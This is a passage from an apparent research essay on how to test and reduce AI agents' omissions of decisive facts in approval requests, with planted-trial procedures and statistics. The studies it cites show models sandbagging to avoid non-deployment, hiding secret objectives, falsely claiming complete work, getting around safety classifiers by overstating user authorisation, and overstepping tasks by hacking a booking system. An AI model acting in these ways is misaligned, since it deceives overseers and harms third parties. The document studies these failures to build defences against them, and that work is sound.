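In most of the failures that OpenAI examined, the model was confused rather than hiding something. It hadn't realised that it had made a mistake, or the instructions were ambiguous. That is reassuring about its motives, but a reviewer still needs the fact. An agent that doesn't know that empty threats are unlawful will not list one as a violation. The fixed form is also limited by its questions. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer them all honestly and still not reveal what they didn't know to ask about.

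One of Barak and colleagues' tests resembles the debt collector's case. The model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted the wrong answers without explicitly saying that it wanted to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but the missing motive could be the material fact for a legal reviewer.

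Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got better results on hidden aims. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges to admit factual errors, then gave it secret objectives, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it not to reveal them. The trained model almost always admitted having a secret objective, while the untrained model always denied it. Under follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the objectives as successfully as the untrained model did.

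Their order of questions is worth copying, because asking a multiple-choice question before open ones drew out more information than starting with "What is your secret objective?", which led to more denials. The result doesn't fully solve the problem of intent, because the secret objectives were written in the model's instructions, where an auditor with the log could have read them.

### When the disclosure would stop the plan

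A model confesses after it has answered, so telling the truth can't reduce its reward for the answer. When an agent asks for approval, an honest report may lead the advisor to reject its plan. Scoring the report separately doesn't protect the agent in this case, because a refusal means it loses the reward for the task.

The honesty may not carry over. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes experiments on models in OpenAI's o3 line that held different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. When a version from late in training believed that the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of breaking promises fell sharply, to 9%. A model like that may confess because it expects a reward for confessing, and stop once approval is worth more. A small reproduction by the blogger abhishuoza, using a model of about 8 billion parameters, is more encouraging. The model's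 confessions stayed honest under instructions that pushed against honesty, except when the instructions amounted to an explicit jailbreak. But those instructions only told the model to hide things, and it lost no task reward by refusing.

A developer can reduce the conflict by giving credit for a plan that the agent abandons after an honest disclosure. For example, a completed plan could score 1, a plan refused after full disclosure 0.8, and a plan whose concealed problem is discovered 0. If audits catch a fraction *a* of concealed problems, hiding one scores 1 − *a* on average, so disclosure scores higher as long as audits catch more than one in five. If disclosure scored 0, hiding would score higher unless audits caught every problem. The credit has to stay below 1, or the agent would have no reason to prefer finishing the job. An agent with less than an 80% chance of completing a lawful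 plan could still gain by inventing an obstacle, so the reviewer should also check that reported obstacles are real.

The company could also copy the lawyer's position more closely by providing an advisor that can't block anything. The agent would describe its real intentions, learn that an empty threat is unlawful and change the plan before asking the reviewer for approval. The developer would keep these conversations out of training. An auditor could read them only if there was evidence that the agent had gone ahead with a plan the advisor called unlawful, similar to the crime-fraud exception.

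The agent might use its confidential conversation with the advisor to find out which facts to leave out of its request to the reviewer. Software could compare what the agent tells each of them and alert the reviewer to any mismatch. This would make the conversation less confidential only for an agent that gives them different accounts.

### Loyalty and candour

Developers also train agents to keep secrets, for good reason. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints to the other side while negotiating a rental. Their training method involves a principal, an agent and an opponent who tries to exploit whatever the agent reveals. The reward for each reply is U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the task and L is the share of the principal's exploitable facts that the opponent can infer, weighted by their seriousness.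 The training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges.

The model does not include an advisor. If the agent treats a reviewer as another outsider, a reply that completes the task earns 1 if it reveals no sensitive facts and 0.5 if it reveals all of them. The facts a reviewer most needs, such as a weak legal position or an intention not to sue, are often the ones an opponent could exploit. Huang and colleagues put legal and safety obligations above secrecy, but an agent still has to recognise when it is talking to someone who needs the facts.

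The law of agency largely avoids the conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that a human agent must act for the principal's benefit, and that the principal's authority never overrides the law. Telling the firm's lawyer about an unlawful threat serves the firm, even if the manager who gave the order would rather the lawyer didn't know.

An AI agent therefore needs to know which parties it should tell everything. The company's software should identify the advisor through a channel that outsiders can't use, because a debtor could write "I am the firm's lawyer" in a text message. The training data should also include advisors, so that the agent learns to give a landlord and a lawyer different answers to the same question.

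### A human lawyer for the agent

Some agents may stay silent because they have nobody to tell. *A Lawyer for AI Agents* (Damien Charlotin, August 2026) discusses an agent that an Australian man set up to book a popular gym class. It hacked the booking system to reserve a place weeks earlier than the rules allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him. Neither this agent nor those in other recent incidents raised the alarm. Charlotin thinks they may have lacked an obvious way to do so, though they could have messaged their principals.

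Charlotin proposes giving agents access to human lawyers, with a safe harbour for agents that incriminate themselves. These lawyers would not answer to the principal, so an agent could tell them about an order it would not want to question directly. He has opened a website where agents can contact him, which he calls partly a joke and partly a trap for rogue agents.

Using the advisor as a trap conflicts with offering agents a safe harbour. If developers used the conversations to penalise agents, training would teach agents not to call, just as penalising confessions would teach them not to confess. It is also doubtful that legal privilege would protect the conversations. An AI agent can't hire a lawyer as a person can, and a company whose agent contacts an outsider on its own initiative may have leaked its secrets without gaining any privilege.

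Both difficulties are smaller if the company appoints the lawyer itself, tells the agent how to reach him and promises not to train on what the agent says. The lawyer would then owe his duties to the company rather than to the manager running the agent. This arrangement makes the lawyer less independent than Charlotin wants, and it would help little if the company's leaders had ordered the unlawful plan.

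## Testing whether an agent discloses what matters

A company that gives its agent credit for unfavourable disclosures can't tell from ordinary use whether the incentive works, because it never hears about most omissions. It can find out by inventing plans that each contain a decisive fact, letting the agent come across it, and checking whether the agent tells the reviewer.

### The procedure

For the factory's AI agent, one trial could run as follows:

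1. The tester writes a plan and one decisive fact. Here the plan is to store 900 litres of thinner, and the fact is a delivery note for another 300 litres at the paint shop.
2. The tester shows the reviewer two complete records that differ only in the note. If the reviewer doesn't refuse with the note and approve without it, the tester discards the plan.
3. The tester puts the note where the agent will meet it during the job, such as the folder that holds the order form.
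4. The agent does the job and writes its own request for approval, while the software logs every file it opens.
5. The reviewer judges the agent's request. A fresh copy of the same reviewer, with the same instructions, judges the complete record.
6. The tester records whether the agent opened the note, whether its request mentioned the 300 litres, and what the reviewer decided each time.

The check in step 2 ensures that leaving the fact out could do harm. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar check on invented refund, insurance and banking requests that each lacked one required item. When they added a verified line supplying the item, AI reviewers approved 86% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model, so the missing item was usually, but not always, the only obstacle to approval.

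When facts matter only in combination, a further check is needed to confirm that the reviewer needs all of them to see the problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in collections of files and confirmed that a model needed every file they had listed for a defect to identify it. The same check would suit the debt-collection firm, where the reviewer needs both the date of the list and the April demands.

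If the agent never opens the note, the trial should be counted separately, because it tests how well the agent searches rather than what it discloses.

### Counting the omissions

Suppose the agent opens the file containing the decisive fact in all 200 trials but leaves the fact out of 30 requests. The reviewer approves 18 of those requests that it would have refused had it known the fact. It refuses the other 12 anyway, perhaps because it asks what the other buildings hold.

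| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission rate | 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| Wrongful-approval rate | 18 of 200 | 9% | 6% to 14% |
| Omissions that the reviewer failed to catch | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |

The omission rate describes the agent, and the last row describes the reviewer. If a company installs a better reviewer, the second and third rates should fall while the first stays the same.

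These Wilson intervals assume 200 separate plans. If the tester ran 20 plans ten times each, the agent would probably behave similarly on each run of a plan, so the trials would provide less information. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same plan, 200 trials provide about as much information as 36 separate plans (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The interval for the omission rate then widens to roughly 7% to 30%.

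An agent that omits nothing in 100 trials may still omit facts in real use. If its true omission rate is r, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so 100 clean trials rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit on the omission rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 clean trials and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit applies only to plans like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

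The tester should also compare the reviewer's two decisions in the 170 trials where the agent mentioned the fact. A slanted request that mentions the 300 litres only in its last line counts as a disclosure, but the reviewer may approve it and yet reject the same action when shown the complete record.

One person can read 200 requests, but a larger test may need an AI judge to decide whether each request mentions the fact. The judge's mistakes distort the count, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Let t be the true omission rate, s the share of omissions that the judge catches, and c the share of full disclosures that it correctly clears. The judge will report an omission rate of

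ts + (1 − t)(1 − c).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which is to solve for t:

t = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If the judge catches 90% of omissions and clears 95% of full disclosures, a reported omission rate of 15% means a true rate of (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 12%. The tester can estimate both of the judge's percentages by checking a sample by hand, though a small sample adds uncertainty.

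### Separating selection from poor communication

An agent may leave out the delivery note because it would sink the plan, or because the agent writes poor summaries. The tester can tell these apart by varying whether the fact hurts the plan, whether the agent gains from approval, and whether anyone asks about the fact.

For the first comparison, the tester needs a helpful fact that is just as decisive. Suppose the site inventory, which the reviewer already has, lists 300 litres in the paint shop, and the note shows that a contractor has since removed them. The reviewer refuses without the note and approves with it. The two notes can have the same layout, length and location, so an agent that merely communicates badly should omit them about equally often.

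Suppose the agent omits the harmful note in 30 of 200 trials and the helpful one in 8 of 200. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 17, which suggests that the agent selects its facts. If it had omitted the helpful note 28 times, the difference would be one point, with an interval from about −6 to 8. That would suggest poor communication, though it wouldn't rule out a small amount of selection.

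In the second comparison, half the agents receive an instruction that mentions approvals as a measure of their performance. If these agents omit more harmful facts but no more of the other facts, they are probably responding to the reward. If nothing changes, the agents may still have learned during training to seek approval without being reminded.

In the third comparison, the reviewer asks half the agents "Does any other building hold thinner?" The answers help to choose a remedy:

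| Harmful facts | Helpful facts | When asked directly | Likely explanation | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often omitted | Seldom omitted | Discloses | The agent selects what it volunteers | Fixed questions, and credit for disclosure |
| Often omitted | Seldom omitted | Still omits | The agent conceals the fact | Software that supplies the facts |
| Often omitted | Often omitted | Discloses | The agent doesn't realise the reviewer needs the fact | Clearer instructions about what to include |
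| Often omitted | Often omitted | Still omits | The agent misread or lost the fact | Better search and memory |

*When Agents Collude* (2026) gives an example of an agent that omits the fact even when asked. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, traded shares on a tip about a merger, and its manager then asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand. In its private reasoning, the model planned to avoid the subject. It replied that its decisions were "based solely on the publicly available market data". This reply left out the tip, and the word "solely" made it false. A tester should record false statements as well as omissions.

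### What studies have found so far

No published study appears to have run this test on requests for legal or safety approval. The closest research covers what agents tell customers, how they report finished work, and how they behave when they have something to gain.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents with a private notepad for reasoning. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. An agent without the notepad explained this, and the customer kept the order. An agent that had to use the notepad didn't mention the limit when it asked her to confirm the cancellation, and she confirmed. The published extract from its notes doesn't mention the limit either, so the agent may have overlooked it rather than withheld it.

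To test whether missing information caused such failures, Li and colleagues matched 214 failed runs with successful runs of the same task. In each failed run, they took the agent's last message before it first changed an order or booking, added the information the successful agent had given, and let the conversation continue. The first change was then correct in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer and 6.5% when they added the failed agent's private notes. Final success rates were similar with the added information (20.3%) and the extra words (19.0%).

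So missing information caused a minority of the wrong actions. The weak effect of the private notes suggests that many of them didn't contain the missing fact in a usable form. The information most often missing was a correction to a customer's mistaken belief or a limit on what the customer could do. Telling the agents to disclose such things raised the success rate of GPT-4o with the notepad from 52.3% to 57.6%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 59.2% to 62.6%. These agents gained nothing by keeping customers ignorant, so the results are evidence of poor communication. Both models are also now old.

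Newer models also leave things out when they report on their own work. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models file-review jobs, including a security audit and a decision on whether to release a payments service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It disclosed this in 20% of those runs, didn't mention it in 27%, and falsely claimed a complete review in 53%.

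Claude Opus 5 would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only omissions, because it never left a gap unmentioned. But it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, so a test must count false claims too.

Another result from the same experiment is closer to the factory's problem. When an agent had read all the evidence for a planted defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time. The other 17% is a rough guide to how often agents fail to pass on a fact they have seen, even when their whole job is to report problems. In most of those cases, the agent may not have noticed the defect. The helpful-fact trials are useful because they measure the same kind of failure when the agent has no motive to withhold the fact.

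In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents broken tools, so they couldn't complete their tasks honestly. When the agents couldn't open a file they needed, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate among the 11 models. Kimi K2 failed to report it in 97.5%. Changing the prompt helped only a little.

Coding agents make real requests for approval when they submit pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 of these requests and found that 1.7% had descriptions that matched the code badly. In a hand-checked group of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, 22% left out significant changes and 45% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. The 1.7% is probably too low, because the automatic score caught only 55% of the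 mismatches in a validation sample. People accepted 28% of the badly described requests and 80% of the others, though we can't tell from the study whether they noticed the mismatches. They could read the code, whereas the factory's reviewer may not be able to see the paint shop.

### Behaviour under pressure to succeed

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between goals. Across nine models and three kinds of task, the added condition raised the rate of deception by an average of 42 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 1.5% of long jobs in the neutral version and 48% with an added condition. A test that doesn't reward the agent for winning approval could therefore make it look much more candid than it is.

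In tasks that involved reporting tool results, incentives made most models deceive more than pressure did. But Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% with an incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, mostly because it refused to do the task. A tester should therefore mention the reward once, in ordinary business language, since an obvious temptation may make the agent more cautious.

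Xu and colleagues also found high rates of deception in legal and financial scenarios, about 73% under the added conditions. These figures combine omissions with false statements and misleading actions, so they aren't omission rates. The AI judge agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 cases, but most of the disagreements were about implicit concealment, the behaviour that matters most here.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it finished a task, but also less honest under pressure. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. What the user authorised is a material fact for almost any reviewer. These and related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs,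 but most outputs presumably involved no request for permission, so the rate among requests could be much higher.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history and used it. Nothing prohibited this, but its final report didn't mention using the solution. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and the output suggested that the model represented its stated reasons as a rationalisation. Anthropic warns that such translations can be wrong. The translation is relevant only to the motive, since the log was enough to reveal the omission.

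### What could make the results misleading

An agent may recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that frontier models can tell tests from real use much better than chance. If an agent recognised half the trials and disclosed everything in those, a measured omission rate of 15% would mean a rate of 30% in the trials it took to be real.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside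 evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Training an agent to disclose can make its test results harder to trust. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness. A company that trains its agent to disclose has the same reason to doubt a better score. It can reduce that doubt by taking real past requests, changing one fact in each, and sending them through the normal queue.

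The reviewer can also misjudge a complete record. One of the models that Yao and colleagues tested approved 14.4% of requests that the written rules clearly denied, even when the customer's note contained nothing relevant. If a reviewer approves an unlawful plan both from the agent's request and from the complete record, the omission seems to have made no difference. The tester should report how often this happens.

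Some answers will also change by chance, so the reviewer should judge a sample of complete records twice. If it refuses the first time and approves the second for 2% of those records, chance would explain less than one of the 18 wrongful approvals.

Both records should arrive as a single message in the same format, because layout can also affect approval. Yao and colleagues sent reviewers the same unverified claim either inside the original request or as a separate message after the word "Noted." Six of seven model settings approved more often when the claim came separately, by up to 43 percentage points. A tester who added the missing fact in a later message would measure this effect along with that of the omission.

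A complete record must also be readable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment with people who approve agents' actions, in which most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from simply showing them the evidence. A summary of the consequences seemed to help further, though the size of that effect was very uncertain, and an incorrect summary could mislead. The tester can state the site total plainly and attach the supporting documents.

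Planted facts may be easier to spot than real ones. A delivery note beside the order form is hard to miss, while a real problem may only show up when someone compares a date in one file with a stack of letters in another. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across connected files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. That made the jobs more realistic but harder than many ordinary ones, so the rates they found don't apply to every task. The best source of planted facts is probably the company's own history of omissions, including pairs of facts that looked harmless separately.

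### Checking real approvals

Every planted plan contains a decisive fact against it, but few real plans do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 real requests are for unlawful plans, that the agent and reviewer perform as they did in the 200 trials, and that the reviewer approves all 950 lawful plans. The reviewer will wrongly approve 9% of the 50 unlawful plans, or four or five, so about 0.5% of its approvals will be wrong.

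The company can look for these by having software pick some approvals at random for a second review, so that neither the agent nor the first reviewer can predict which ones. The second reviewer receives everything the agent had opened, the relevant data from the company's systems, and any earlier requests, but not the first decision. A person then examines each case where the two reviewers disagree. The company has to save the full record at the moment of approval, because the paint shop's inventory may be different a month later.

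A small sample will often miss errors this rare. If 0.47% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 62% chance of containing none. Twelve clean monthly samples of 100 would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.25%, provided the second reviewer catches every error.

The company can find more errors with the same effort by sampling dangerous plans more heavily. If it re-reviews half the approvals of dangerous plans and a tenth of the routine ones, each error it finds in the first group represents two, and each in the second represents ten. Finding four errors among the dangerous plans and three among the routine ones would suggest about 38 in total.

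Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, showed that people can audit real reports this way. They drew sessions at random from a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also built an AI detector that did considerably better than asking a model to find unfaithful claims. A company could run such a detector on every request, but it would still need random re-review to find omissions because the detector, like the FBI's file check, examines only the claims a request makes.

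The number of problems an agent volunteers is a poor substitute for either check. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, although it solved only 290 of the tasks and wrongly claimed success on 64. If the agent discloses fewer unfavourable facts after a model update, the company should repeat the planted trials before concluding that the plans have improved.

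Once the agent has sent 40,000 text messages, a second review can't recall them. For plans that the company can't reverse, the software should draw the sample before the agent acts and hold the sampled plans until the second reviewer has answered.
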